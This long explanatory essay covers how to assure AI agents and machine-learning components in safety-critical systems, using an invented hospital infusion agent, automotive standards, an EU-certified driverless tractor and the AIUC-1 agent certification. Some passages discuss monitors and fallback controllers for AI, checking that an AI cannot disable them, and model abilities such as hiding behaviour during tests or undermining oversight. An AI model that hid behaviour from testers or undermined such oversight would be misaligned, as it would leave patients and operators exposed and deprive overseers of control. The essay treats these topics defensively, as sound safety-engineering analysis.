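As with the contracts, the ward's argument works only if the database's rate is safe. If the hospital left that goal out of the argument, Kelly's checks would expose the problem. The ward needs a limit that suits each patient, but the gate's module supports only a limit of 20, so the goals don't match. If the gate's developers had recorded that they chose 20 for adults with healthy kidneys, the consistency check would also fail, because the ward treats other patients. If the hospital instead cited the database's goal, the reference would point to a module that doesn't exist.

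The hospital could pay the database company to guarantee prompt updates and supply the evidence, or have a pharmacist compare the database with the manufacturer's latest instructions. It could also narrow the safety case's context to exclude patients with weak kidneys. The case would then be sound without any new evidence, but the hospital would need a reliable way to prevent the agent from being used for those patients.

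Modules help less with unannounced changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the supplier of a language model may update it outside the system owner's control. After such an update, the hospital's 1,000 test results describe a model that is no longer in use. Under the contract between the modules, the hospital would check the agent again, but only if the hospital knew about the change.

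### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

Even without updates, 1,000 tests are modest evidence for a language model, because it may later receive an unusual order. Some engineers want stronger evidence about the model itself ("safe AI"), while others want a system that stays safe when the model is wrong. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue for the second approach in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*.

Their preferred design starts with a plant that already has an ordinary controller and a separate safety function, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Engineers add an AI controller and a monitor that watches the state of the plant. If the AI performs badly, the monitor returns control to the old controller, and if the old controller also fails, the safety function acts as it did before. A bad AI may cause unnecessary shutdowns, but the engineers can keep the old safety argument almost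 unchanged, adding only that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the safety function.

Without a separate safety function, the safety argument is harder to make. Engineers have to show that the monitor detects trouble in time, that the old controller can recover from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can disable the old controller. Winther and Fredriksen say that this depends mainly on how fast the system can change state. It also depends on whether the system has a safe state to fall back on. A reactor can shut down, but abruptly cutting the dose of a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure can cause serious harm.

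The position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Engineers can justify trust in conventional software because they know how it works. They don't know how a neural network works, so they should treat it as an untrusted black box and check it from outside. If the system has a specific purpose, they can identify the possible harms, work out how dependable the system must be, and arrange several layers of protection so that no single failure causes an accident.

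Bloomfield and Rushby concede that this gets harder with a general-purpose language model that uses tools. Correct behaviour is difficult to specify for such an agent, and the outside checker will probably involve more AI.

Supporters of "safe AI" can build on that concession. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know whether customers will use it to write advertisements or to dose patients, and so cannot identify hazards from its purpose. Habli and colleagues report that developers have instead focused on what a model can do, and describe a proposal by Clymer and colleagues that includes arguments that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would contain it, or that it behaves in a trustworthy way. Some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining oversight, are worrying in any application.

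Outside checks also depend on facts about the model. Showing that an AI cannot disable the fallback is fairly easy if the AI only outputs a number. If it is an agent that can write and run programs, the engineers need to know what it could do with them. If the checker is a second language model, the engineers also need evidence about that model, including whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

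Advocates of safe use can fairly reply that even if the model's developer has no particular purpose in mind, the hospital does, and the hospital can list the ways a wrong infusion hurts people. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing it, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that ordinary software can check the answers to some problems that only AI can solve. If the checker has to be AI, they want it to differ from the model it checks and to be demonstrably more reliable. They doubt that further training can make a language model dependable, because it has an enormous number of defects, each of them rare.

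Feakins and colleagues also object to many safety cases written by AI researchers, which tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests revealed no dangerous behaviour. Aerospace engineers test engines against bird strikes, but they also rely on decisions made throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm.

The advocates of safe use have the better case on the infusion rate. If the limit for each patient is correct, a few lines of ordinary software can block any request that exceeds it, and no feasible number of tests would justify as much confidence in the agent. But the hospital also needs the agent to open the right patient's record and choose the drug the doctor meant. No simple rule can enforce this, so either a person has to check or the hospital needs evidence about the model.

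Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, also favour assuring the whole system over trying to make the model its trusted core. They propose that a component that uses AI should accompany each answer with supporting evidence, the period for which the answer is valid and a measure of uncertainty, and should report "unknown" when its assumptions fail. This would make outside checks easier.

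### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues at the University of York include both kinds of evidence in one safety case. Their BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument consists of linked GSN modules.

The top module concerns ethics, including whether the benefits and risks are distributed fairly among the people affected. It depends on a module about the whole system, which covers hazards, human oversight and what happens when the system leaves the conditions it was designed for. Two possible modules about the AI model come below this. The module for a model with a specific purpose traces the model's requirements to the system's hazards. The module for a general-purpose model covers its capabilities and safeguards. A system may need both, since developers often adapt general-purpose models to particular tasks.

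One of the group's examples is an AI that learned to recommend doses for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors on the team knew that sudden changes in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can do serious harm. The researchers therefore counted large changes and found them in 35 percent of the AI's recommendations, against 3 percent of the doctors' decisions for the same patients. After they gave the model information about dose changes and penalised large ones during training, the figure fell to 8 percent. These figures are evidence about the model, but the researchers knew to measure dose changes because they had started from a clinical hazard.

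In another example, from intensive care, the written procedure requires nurses to wait for a prescription before starting an infusion, but in an emergency a doctor may tell them to start before the prescription is written. Software that required an electronic prescription could delay an urgent drug. The modular case for the invented hospital would not cover this hazard, because its top goal is only about infusion rates that are too high.

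The York modules are templates, and users have to supply the details and evidence. In the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, Habli called the work an "actionable position paper", and the paper calls for case studies on real systems. The module for a general-purpose model is likely to be the hardest for an integrator to fill in. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) extends the BIG argument to organisations that build closed models into safety-critical systems, and notes that these models can be too complex for established methods to handle.

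### Combining evidence automatically

People assemble the York argument by hand, which is slow if a company updates its software every day. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes the Composable Assurance Framework to automate much of the work. Its basic unit is a record with six fields: the property, a plain-language description, the measurement method, the result, the conditions under which the result holds, and the evidence. The evidence includes a digital fingerprint of the exact file tested, so a result for one version cannot be mistaken for a result for another.

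The framework has three kinds of rule for combining these records. Propagation rules update a result when a component changes, aggregation rules combine results from several components, and dependency rules make one claim valid only if others are. Software applies the rules after every change and blocks a release that breaks the organisation's safety policy.

Zhao illustrates this with a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection starts with 8,000 documents that are 95 percent accurate, and an update adds 2,000 that are 80 percent accurate. The propagation rule takes a weighted average:

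(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

Under a dependency rule, the search model's test scores count only if its training finished properly. After release, a monitor detects that the share of wrong answers has risen from 2 to 5 percent. The policy requires an alert at 3 percent and a return to the previous version above 4 percent, so the software does both.

The bookkeeping is useful, but the example's rules are less safe than they look. The 92 percent figure is an average over documents, and users consult some documents more than others. If all the advice about weak kidneys is in the new batch, a doctor asking about kidneys gets 80 percent accuracy. Returning to the earlier version may not help either, since Zhao attributes the errors to questions on topics the original documents covered poorly.

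Zhao also suggests a cautious rule for two models that vote, which is to give the pair the lower of their scores. With scores of 0.8 and 0.6, this gives 0.6. But if the models never fail on the same input, both are right on only 40 percent of inputs, and they disagree on the rest. If the tie-break always picks the wrong model, the pair scores 0.4. An integrator needs a proof or a test of each combining rule, as well as of each component.

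### Calculating confidence in the whole argument

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, by Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), offers a more general way to calculate with evidence of mixed quality. It replaces true and false with "opinions" from a system called subjective logic. An opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. With *r* pieces of evidence for the claim and *s* against it, they are

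*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*), *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*), *u* = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

where *W* is usually 2. The hospital's 1,000 successful tests give a belief of 0.998 and an uncertainty of 0.002. With no evidence at all, the uncertainty is 1.

Each link in a GSN diagram then becomes a calculation. One formula combines sub-goals when the goal needs all of them, another applies when any one would be enough, and a third pools independent evidence for the same claim. Each link is also assigned an opinion, because a premise can be true and still support its conclusion poorly.

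In the paper's example, the researchers gave every link a belief of 0.95, assuming its premise holds. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim was only 0.86. When belief in the three items of evidence was 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, belief in the top claim fell to 0.74. These numbers illustrate the method and don't describe a real system, but they show how doubt accumulates in a long argument even when each step looks strong.

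The expected probability of a claim is *b* + *a* × *u*, where *b* is belief, *u* is uncertainty and *a* is a starting probability, often set to 0.5. For the hospital's database, *b* is 0 and *u* is 1, so the expected probability is 0.5. Even with complete confidence in everything else, the hospital's top claim would also be 0.5. That figure comes entirely from the default, but a manager who saw only the final number might take it for a finding about the database. Reporting belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately makes it clearer that the hospital knows nothing about the database.

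Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas for pooling and combining evidence assume independence, which real evidence often lacks, for example when several measurements use the same data. If two departments each reported on the same 1,000 orders, pooling their reports would count 2,000 orders. They also note that few practitioners calculate confidence, mainly because it takes extra effort and there is too little guidance.

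Rushby (2017) mentions in a talk that two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, examined 12 earlier proposals for quantifying confidence. They showed that such methods can give implausible results. Such calculations seem most useful for finding the weakest part of an argument and least useful as a reason to put a system into service.

### Whether safety cases improve safety

Good evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is lacking. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, report this criticism and say that industries adopt them on "face validity rather than conclusive evidence of their utility".

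Reviews of practice don't establish whether safety cases reduce accidents. A report for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) classifies 12 uses of assurance cases, the broader family that includes safety cases, from a range of fields, and reviews methods for evaluating them. A collection of examples can show how people use assurance cases, but not whether the same systems would have had more accidents without them. Historical comparisons are also difficult because several industries adopted safety cases just after a disaster, when other reforms were likely under way, so a later fall in accidents could have many causes.

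The best-known evidence against safety cases is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The review that followed warned that a safety case can become a paper exercise. One accident shows that a safety case can fail badly, but not how often.

Some critics think the safety case format itself encourages the problem, because people who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, argues that safety cases make developers reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers who make a proper safety case gather evidence about risks from the start of development, when the findings can still change the design.

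The sepsis study gives a little support to that reply, since the researchers looked for a hazard, found it and reduced it. But they worked with records of past patients and had no comparison group, so they may well have found the sudden dose changes without a safety argument. A controlled trial would be more informative. Researchers could plant known faults in a design, ask some teams to write a safety case and others to review the design in their usual way, and count the faults each group finds.

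## What component certificates cover under safety standards

Engineers who build cars, trains or medical devices from bought parts rarely write a safety argument from scratch, because their industries have standards that divide the work between the supplier of a part and the company that installs it. Under the standard for road vehicles, which has one of the more detailed arrangements, a supplier may design a part for an assumed vehicle, provided it documents its assumptions and the carmaker checks them against the real vehicle.

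### A part designed for an imagined vehicle

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Engineers start with a function of the vehicle, such as the airbag system, and identify how it could malfunction dangerously. They rate each dangerous event for severity (S1 to S3), for exposure, meaning how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would matter (E1 to E4), and for controllability, meaning how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid harm (C1 to C3). The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with higher levels requiring stricter development and testing. The standard uses a table to assign the level, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. Lower totals require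 only ordinary quality management.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012), the guideline to the standard's first edition, uses the airbag as an example. One hazard is that the airbag inflates by mistake, so the safety goal is that it inflates only in a crash that requires it. Designers can meet this goal with two independent accelerometers that point along different axes and two independent firing circuits that must both close for the airbag to inflate.

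A company that makes accelerometers for many carmakers cannot work this way, because it has no vehicle to analyse. ISO 26262 allows it to develop a "safety element out of context" instead, where "element" is the standard's general word for a part of a system. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues describe the procedure in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*. The supplier assumes what a carmaker would normally tell it, including the safety concept for the vehicle function and how the surrounding parts behave. It derives requirements for its own hardware and software from those assumptions, then designs and tests the element much as it would any other.

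The supplier gives the carmaker its assumptions along with the product. *Exploring safety elements out of context* (2026), by the testing and certification company Intertek, lists what the carmaker should receive. The list includes the conditions that the final vehicle must meet, such as time limits and protections elsewhere in the vehicle, and the limits on the part's electrical connections and environment. It also includes the safety requirements, the analyses of how the part can fail, and the evidence that the part meets its requirements in the assumed context. The safety manual explains how the carmaker must integrate, configure, test and validate the part.

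Manuals explicitly assign this work to the integrator. For example, Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of a manual for the company's chips, states that all assumptions of use "shall be verified and fulfilled by the System Integrator". Microchip also requires integrators to comply with the diagnostic mechanisms they select, so the chip's safety depends partly on work the buyer does after the purchase.

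A certificate for such a component usually names the product and version, the parts of ISO 26262 that the assessors applied, the highest ASIL the product is suitable for and the safety manual whose conditions apply. It records the assessors' judgement that the supplier followed the standard and that the product meets its assumed requirements. The carmaker still has to find the vehicle's hazards, show that the assumed requirements are the right ones, meet every condition in the manual and test the component in the vehicle. ISO 26262 requires reviews, audits and assessments by people with a stated degree of independence, but they may work for the same company, and no outside certificate is required. Suppliers buy certificates mostly because customers ask for them.

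The supplier can only guess the ASIL on the certificate, because the level depends on a hazard of the whole vehicle. Suppose a wrong speed signal could cause a fatal crash (S3) in everyday driving (E4), but most drivers would notice and brake (C2). These ratings add up to 9, so the carmaker needs ASIL C. If the carmaker then sells a driverless version, nobody is there to brake, so controllability becomes C3 and the total rises to 10, which requires ASIL D. A speed sensor certified up to ASIL C is no longer good enough, even though the sensor is the same.

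The word "safe" can mislead too. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, defines "implicitly safe" software as having no specific safety function but having dedicated timing properties, such as freedom from deadlock, under the conditions in its safety manual. A carmaker can build on such software but cannot count it as protection against any hazard.

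### Checking the assumptions

Šljivo and colleagues observe that ISO 26262 specifies what information integrators need about a reusable part but gives little guidance on reusing it systematically. They try to fill the gap with contracts of the kind theorists use. As an example, they develop software that moves a construction machine's lifting arm to a preset position, then reuse it in two machines.

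Each part has two kinds of contract. In a strong contract ⟨*A*, *G*⟩, the assumption *A* must hold in every machine that uses the part, and the part always guarantees *G*. A weak contract ⟨*B*, *H*⟩ adds a guarantee *H* that applies only in machines where *B* holds as well as *A*. For the lifting arm, *A* might be that an engineer has set every parameter within its permitted range. *B* might be that the arm has certain dimensions, and *H* a stated accuracy for arms of that size. This lets a supplier provide the part for two different machines without promising the same accuracy in both, and each integrator can see which promises apply.

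The check at integration can fail in several ways. If two contracts contradict each other, somebody has to rewrite them or choose another component. If the vehicle doesn't satisfy an assumption, the integrator can modify or replace the component, or redesign the vehicle, for instance by adding a wrapper that converts a signal to the format the component expects. The integrator might also judge, after an impact analysis, that the mismatch doesn't affect any safety goal and leave it alone.

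Missing assumptions are harder to deal with. Šljivo and colleagues give the example of two programs whose suppliers both guarantee their timing. One supplier made the guarantee conditional on the settings of the compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions. The other supplier left the compiler out of its contract. A careful engineer who compares the contracts will notice the difference and ask whether the second program's timing also depends on the compiler. If both suppliers had left it out, the engineer could not have found the omission by comparing the contracts.

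Dividing the work can also make responsibility unclear. *Safety Element out of Context* (Schneider, Brandstaetter et al., 2012) found that requirements based on assumptions are inherently ambiguous, which makes it hard to assign responsibility along a supply chain that may run from chip maker to parts supplier to carmaker. Companies that develop a part together for a known vehicle can settle such questions by agreement, but a supplier selling a finished chip from a catalogue may never speak to the engineers who install it.

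A more basic limit is that ISO 26262 concerns malfunctions, not how well a system performs when it works as intended. ISO 21448 covers hazards that come from limited performance or gaps in the specification. The overdose in the invented hospital belongs to this second group because no part malfunctioned.

### Four other routes

Other industries divide the work along similar lines, but they differ in how much the supplier has to provide.

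| Route | What the supplier provides | What the integrator has to do | Who signs for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles: safety element out of context (ISO 26262) | The part, evidence and a safety manual | Check every assumption against the vehicle | The carmaker |
| Industrial systems: compliant item (IEC 61508) | The part, its claimed capability and a safety manual | Show that the combined parts reach the required level | The organisation responsible for the complete safety system |
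| Aircraft: reusable software component (FAA AC 20-148) | Software, evidence and a list of limitations | Finish the open tasks and test the installed software | The applicant for approval of the aircraft or equipment |
| Railways: generic product safety case (EN 50129) | A safety case with conditions for use | Meet each condition or pass it on | The organisation presenting the safety case for the installation |
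| Medical devices: software of unknown provenance (IEC 62304) | Possibly nothing | Define what the software must do and control the risks | The device manufacturer |

IEC 61508 is the general standard from which ISO 26262 developed. Under it, a compliant item is anything for which a supplier claims compliance with particular clauses of the standard. A system doesn't automatically have the safety integrity level (SIL) of its parts, because the parts' chances of failure add up. A SIL 3 protective function that acts only when needed must fail, on average, on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. If a shutdown function consists of a sensor, a controller and a valve, and each fails on 4 in 10,000 demands, each part is within the SIL 3 range. But all three have to work, so a function built from these parts alone fails on about 12 in 10,000 demands, which is only SIL 2.

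In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced a limited way to certify software components separately when it issued AC 20-148 in 2004, three years after Rushby wrote that regulators had no established way to do so. Under this circular, the FAA can write a letter accepting the software evidence for a component, typically an operating system, for reuse, so that the next project doesn't have to repeat all the work. The supplier has to state which objectives of the aviation software guideline it has met fully, met partly or left to others. The first acceptance takes place within a real aircraft or equipment project, and the letter doesn't permit anyone to install the software in another aircraft.

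Railways use a chain of safety cases. A generic product safety case covers a product, such as a signalling computer, for any suitable use. A generic application safety case covers a type of use, such as level crossings, and a specific application safety case covers one installation. Each lists safety-related application conditions. The next safety case must show that each condition has been met or add it to its own list. A condition that engineers cannot meet through design may therefore end up in the railway's operating rules as an instruction to a signaller, which works only if the signaller knows about it. An independent assessor examines the safety case, and a safety authority then decides whether to accept it.

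Medical software has the least demanding route for suppliers. "Software of unknown provenance" is existing software that was not developed for use in a medical device, or that lacks adequate development records. A device manufacturer may still use it. Depending on how dangerous a failure would be, the manufacturer has to specify what the software must do and what it needs to run, record its exact version, and review the developer's published list of known faults.

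If a manufacturer sold the invented hospital's agent as a medical device, the drug database would come close to this category. The manufacturer would have to write down that the rates must be current. But the method suits a software library copied into a product better than a service on someone else's computers. An engineer can record a library's version and know it will be the same next week, whereas the database company could change its records overnight without the manufacturer noticing.

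### Where an AI system fits in a vehicle

ISO 26262 had no companion document for neural networks until December 2024, when ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is less formal than a full international standard. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains how the two documents fit together. ISO 26262 still covers the vehicle function as a whole and all the ordinary parts, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and the trained model inside it. ISO 26262 also covers any conventional program that cleans up the data before the model receives it, even if engineers count that program as part of the AI system.

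The researchers' example is a model that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. A wrong estimate could lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, to thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself uncontrollably. The researchers surround the model with a simple monitor that contains no AI, reads the battery's voltage and temperature, and can block the model's output. If the monitor could intervene in every way the model might fail, engineers could assign the safety requirements to the monitor and verify it by conventional methods. In this case it can't, so the model remains responsible for handling some faults, such as an input that sticks at a plausible value or oscillates, and the new specification must address them.

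BSI, the British standards body, published a longer example in which a neural network recognises stop signs. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, starts with the vehicle. Engineers decide how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles, estimate how many it will meet, and consider how quickly it can brake. From this they derive three requirements for the network:

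- It must detect stop signs on the planned path in 95 percent of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Its rate of false detections must be low, with 99 percent as the threshold for each frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The three original requirements become a single score that software developers can measure. Mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and position errors, must be at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction. Hawkins notes that somebody must justify why this score is enough to satisfy the original requirements. The developers then set requirements for the training data, train many candidate networks and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms. People who took no part in development assemble a separate set of images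 for the final tests.

The example contains several assumptions of use. The developers train on about 52,000 images from German roads and remove signs that don't apply on British roads. They accept that the vehicle's camera differs from the one that took the images, because its performance is comparable. They also start from a network used in an autonomous truck, reasoning that the two vehicles encounter similar scenes. Each of these judgements may be reasonable, but together they show how much of the evidence for a neural network comes from sources other than the vehicle it will control.

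Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developers must also report the network's limits to the engineers responsible for the vehicle. In the tests, for example, the chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the scale used. Knowing this, the engineers could have the car slow down in thick fog or not drive in it at all. The supplier of a safety element out of context also reports its limits, but only once, in a manual. Here, the engineers can change the vehicle's design in response to the network's limits while both are still in development.

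The 95 percent requirement in the example applies to frames, but safety depends on whether the vehicle stops at each sign. If the network missed frames independently, the chance of missing five in a row would be 0.05⁵, about 3 in 10 million. But a network could also reach 95 percent by detecting 19 signs in every frame and never detecting the twentieth, which a branch partly covers. The car would then drive past one stop sign in 20. Hawkins points out that the vehicle gets several chances to detect each sign, but those chances help much less if the same branch blocks the view every time. A requirement for each individual sign, or a limit on consecutive misses, would rule out such a network.

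Outside road vehicles, standards writers have moved more slowly. In 2024, ISO and IEC published a joint technical report, TR 5469, which sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing functional-safety standards can handle, technology that needs additional methods engineers can identify, and technology for which no adequate set of methods is known. The report contains no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still in draft in 2025, is meant to supply them, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. As a technical specification, it will carry less authority than IEC 61508, which is a full international standard.

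### The European rule for machinery and Oxa's tractor

European law will soon require outside assessment for some AI, before those standards have settled. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Most manufacturers can still assess their own machines and attach the CE mark, which a machine needs for sale in the European Union. But manufacturers of products listed in Part A of the regulation's first annex must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

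Two entries on that list cover systems that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to ensure a safety function. One is for safety components sold separately, and the other is for machines with such a system built in. For those machines, the law requires third-party examination "in respect only of those systems". A third party must therefore examine the AI that detects people in front of a driverless vehicle, but not necessarily the vehicle's brakes.

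The notified body can examine a sample of the product, after which the manufacturer ensures that production matches it. The notified body can instead approve and monitor the company's whole quality system, or examine each machine individually. In every case the manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for the machine. Partly completed machinery, such as a robot arm that can do nothing useful until somebody installs it, is the regulation's equivalent of a part sold for an unknown system. Its maker supplies assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation, and the company that completes the machine has to make the declaration of conformity for the whole.

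The phrase "self-evolving" may cause arguments, because many companies train a neural network, fix its parameters and sell it in that form, and they might say the product no longer evolves. TÜV SÜD's *From Cybersecurity to Risk Assessment* (2026) reported in July that there was still considerable uncertainty about how to apply the rules, especially on cybersecurity, risk assessment, substantial modification and harmonised standards. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, its product is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Without such a standard, the manufacturer and the notified body have to work out what the law's general wording means for a neural network.

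TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has already certified one such machine under the new rules. In December 2026 the British company Oxa announced the certification of its driverless terminal tractor, which moves trailers around ports and distribution centres. *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* (Browning, 2026) reports that the assessment covered the tractor's cybersecurity and the functions that perceive obstacles and avoid collisions. The tractor is the first machinery certified by TÜV SÜD in which AI performs safety functions. Oxa's chief executive, Paul Newman, told Browning that manufacturers "can no longer" declare such machinery compliant themselves. His reading of the rules is broader than the words "self-evolving" strictly support, though notified bodies may end up applying them that way.

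TÜV SÜD had previously assessed a driverless tractor for the Munich company Fernride, under the older directive. It examined a concept for safety and cybersecurity, and the company described its work as preparation for further steps towards a CE mark, whereas Oxa has a certificate for an actual model.

Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) reports that Oxa will sign the declaration of conformity as manufacturer of the complete vehicle, and will not sell its driving software as a separate component for someone else to certify. A port that buys the tractor can therefore hold one company to the declaration for the whole vehicle, unlike the hypothetical hospital, which had no such company.

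The certificate is evidence about only one specified configuration of the vehicle, and operators remain responsible for assessing the risks at their own sites. A tractor that reliably stops for a person in an open yard may have less time to react where people step out from between stacked containers. Oxa also offers the same sensors, computers and software, as a package called NexSys, for fitting to existing industrial vehicles, but a converted tractor with worse brakes or a different sensor position would be another configuration. The first certified tractors are on their way to Dubai, where the European regulation does not apply. The certificate can reassure a customer or an insurer there, but it is not a legal permit.

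Neither account gives a performance level for the certified safety functions. Performance levels are the usual measure for machinery and run from a to e. At level d, for example, the probability of a dangerous failure is below one in a million per hour. A level would help buyers compare the tractor's AI with a conventional laser scanner, but the calculation mainly counts hardware failures, and a neural network can overlook a person while all its hardware is working. Buyers would also want to know how often the tractor failed to detect people in tests, and under what conditions.

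Oxa evidently expects to update the software, since NexSys includes tools for testing each release before it reaches the vehicles. When a notified body has examined a type of machine, the manufacturer has to inform that body of changes that could affect compliance. This is harder to judge for a retrained network than for a new brake, because retraining can alter the network's response to almost any image.

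### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

AI agents that work only with software have no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation's examination. In 2025, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a private, voluntary certification scheme. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

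Some controls require documentation. One, as reproduced by LatticeFlow, requires the company to establish a policy on how it uses customers' data and to tell customers about it. Others limit the agent itself, for example by letting it access only information relevant to its task. This difference affects how much assurance the certificate gives. Zeltser advises buyers to look at the tests behind the safety and society controls in particular, because documentation alone can satisfy some of those controls.

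According to Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited, certification has three steps. AIUC first helps the company fix any gaps between its practices and the requirements. AIUC then tests the working system with realistic attacks, looking for prompt injection, data leaks, fabricated answers, harmful output and unsafe tool calls. Finally, the auditor examines the evidence and judges whether the company meets the requirements. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers this kind of audit, covering policies, processes and operational controls.

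Certified companies have an audit every year and technical tests every quarter. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, outside evaluators must test at least every three months for harmful output and for answers beyond the agent's intended scope. This is more frequent than most functional-safety assessments, which makes sense because a supplier can replace a language model far more easily than a carmaker can replace an airbag. But if the supplier updates the model the day after a quarterly test, the certified agent could run for three months on a model that nobody has tested in that role.

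AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, recommends that banks reassess an agent after any material change, such as a new model version, supplier, tool, data source or permission. It also argues that assessing the language model alone cannot show whether a particular agent is under adequate control, because the outcome depends on the tools, data, permissions and people around it. This advice is good and close to Leveson's view of safety, but it is addressed to banks and doesn't mean that every AIUC-1 certificate covers all those things.

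According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent. The applicant decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools, data and setting to include. If a buyer's agent uses an additional database, the product may carry the certificate even though nobody audited that configuration. Zeltser recommends checking exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

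For tools supplied by other companies, the most relevant controls are those on tool calls. AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund or call the wrong payment tool. The company would have to show that it restricts which tools the agent can use, limits the rate or value of transactions and logs tool calls. It might also require a person to approve sensitive actions. A tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, read restricted data or make decisions outside its scope.

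The hypothetical hospital could satisfy all of these controls and still give the overdose. In the refund example, AIUC's stated objective is to keep the agent to approved tools and within its authority. An agent that calls an approved tool and gets an outdated answer still meets that objective. An assessor who tested for outdated data might catch the problem, but AIUC doesn't suggest such a test in that example.

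AIUC's business has attracted more criticism than its controls. The company wrote the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies were paid by the companies they rated. The auditors have a similar conflict, because the companies they audit choose and pay them. Sensiba, another audit firm, announced a provisional accreditation while the audit it needed for full accreditation was still under way.

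AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would bear losses on agents they had wrongly certified. The argument has some merit. In the 1890s, fire insurers in Chicago helped finance the electrical testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because they wanted fewer fires. But an insurer can also make money on a mediocre product by charging a higher premium or excluding the most dangerous losses from the policy. The incentive also works slowly, because claims may arrive years after the certificates are sold. And it applies only to insured losses, so AIUC would pay nothing for a patient's injury that the policy didn't cover.

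Companies pay both AIUC and TÜV SÜD to assess them, but TÜV SÜD, as a notified body, is subject to outside control. A member state authorises a notified body and can withdraw the authorisation, and the body may not act as a consultant on the products it assesses. AIUC supervises its own scheme and, according to Schellman, helps applicants prepare for tests that AIUC then runs.

An ISO 26262 assessment starts from hazards to people, even if the supplier had to assume them, and the ASIL sets how much evidence is enough. AIUC-1 starts from a catalogue of common agent failures, most of which apply equally to an agent that answers questions about parcels and one that drafts medication doses. This makes AIUC-1 useful for finding familiar weaknesses that ISO 26262 was not designed to find, such as prompt injection, but less useful to a hospital deciding whether a particular error could kill someone.

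The automotive safety manual would be worth copying. If the makers of the hospital's agent had to list every condition the hospital must check, one obvious entry would be "the database holds the current rate for this patient's condition." AIUC recommends that banks record each approved agent's limits and remaining risks, and that the bank, rather than the assessor, decide whether to accept them. A hospital could make the same decision properly only if the list came with the certificate.

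## Bugs found in and around formally verified software

The proof of the tool gate in the invented hospital is about a mathematical model of the gate. To apply it to the program on the ward, the hospital has to trust several things that nobody has proved, which engineers call the trusted computing base. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) includes in this base the specification, the tools that check the proof and build the program, and everything the program needs when it runs.

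| What the proof takes on trust | How the gate could fail if the trust is misplaced |
|---|---|
| Specification | It sets the same limit of 20 for every patient |
| Proof tools | The checker crashes and the build software reports success |
| Compiler | It mistranslates the comparison between the rate and the limit |
| Operating system and hardware | Another program overwrites the stored limit |
| Unverified code around the gate | The code that sends an approved rate to the pump drops the decimal point from 1.8 |

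### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

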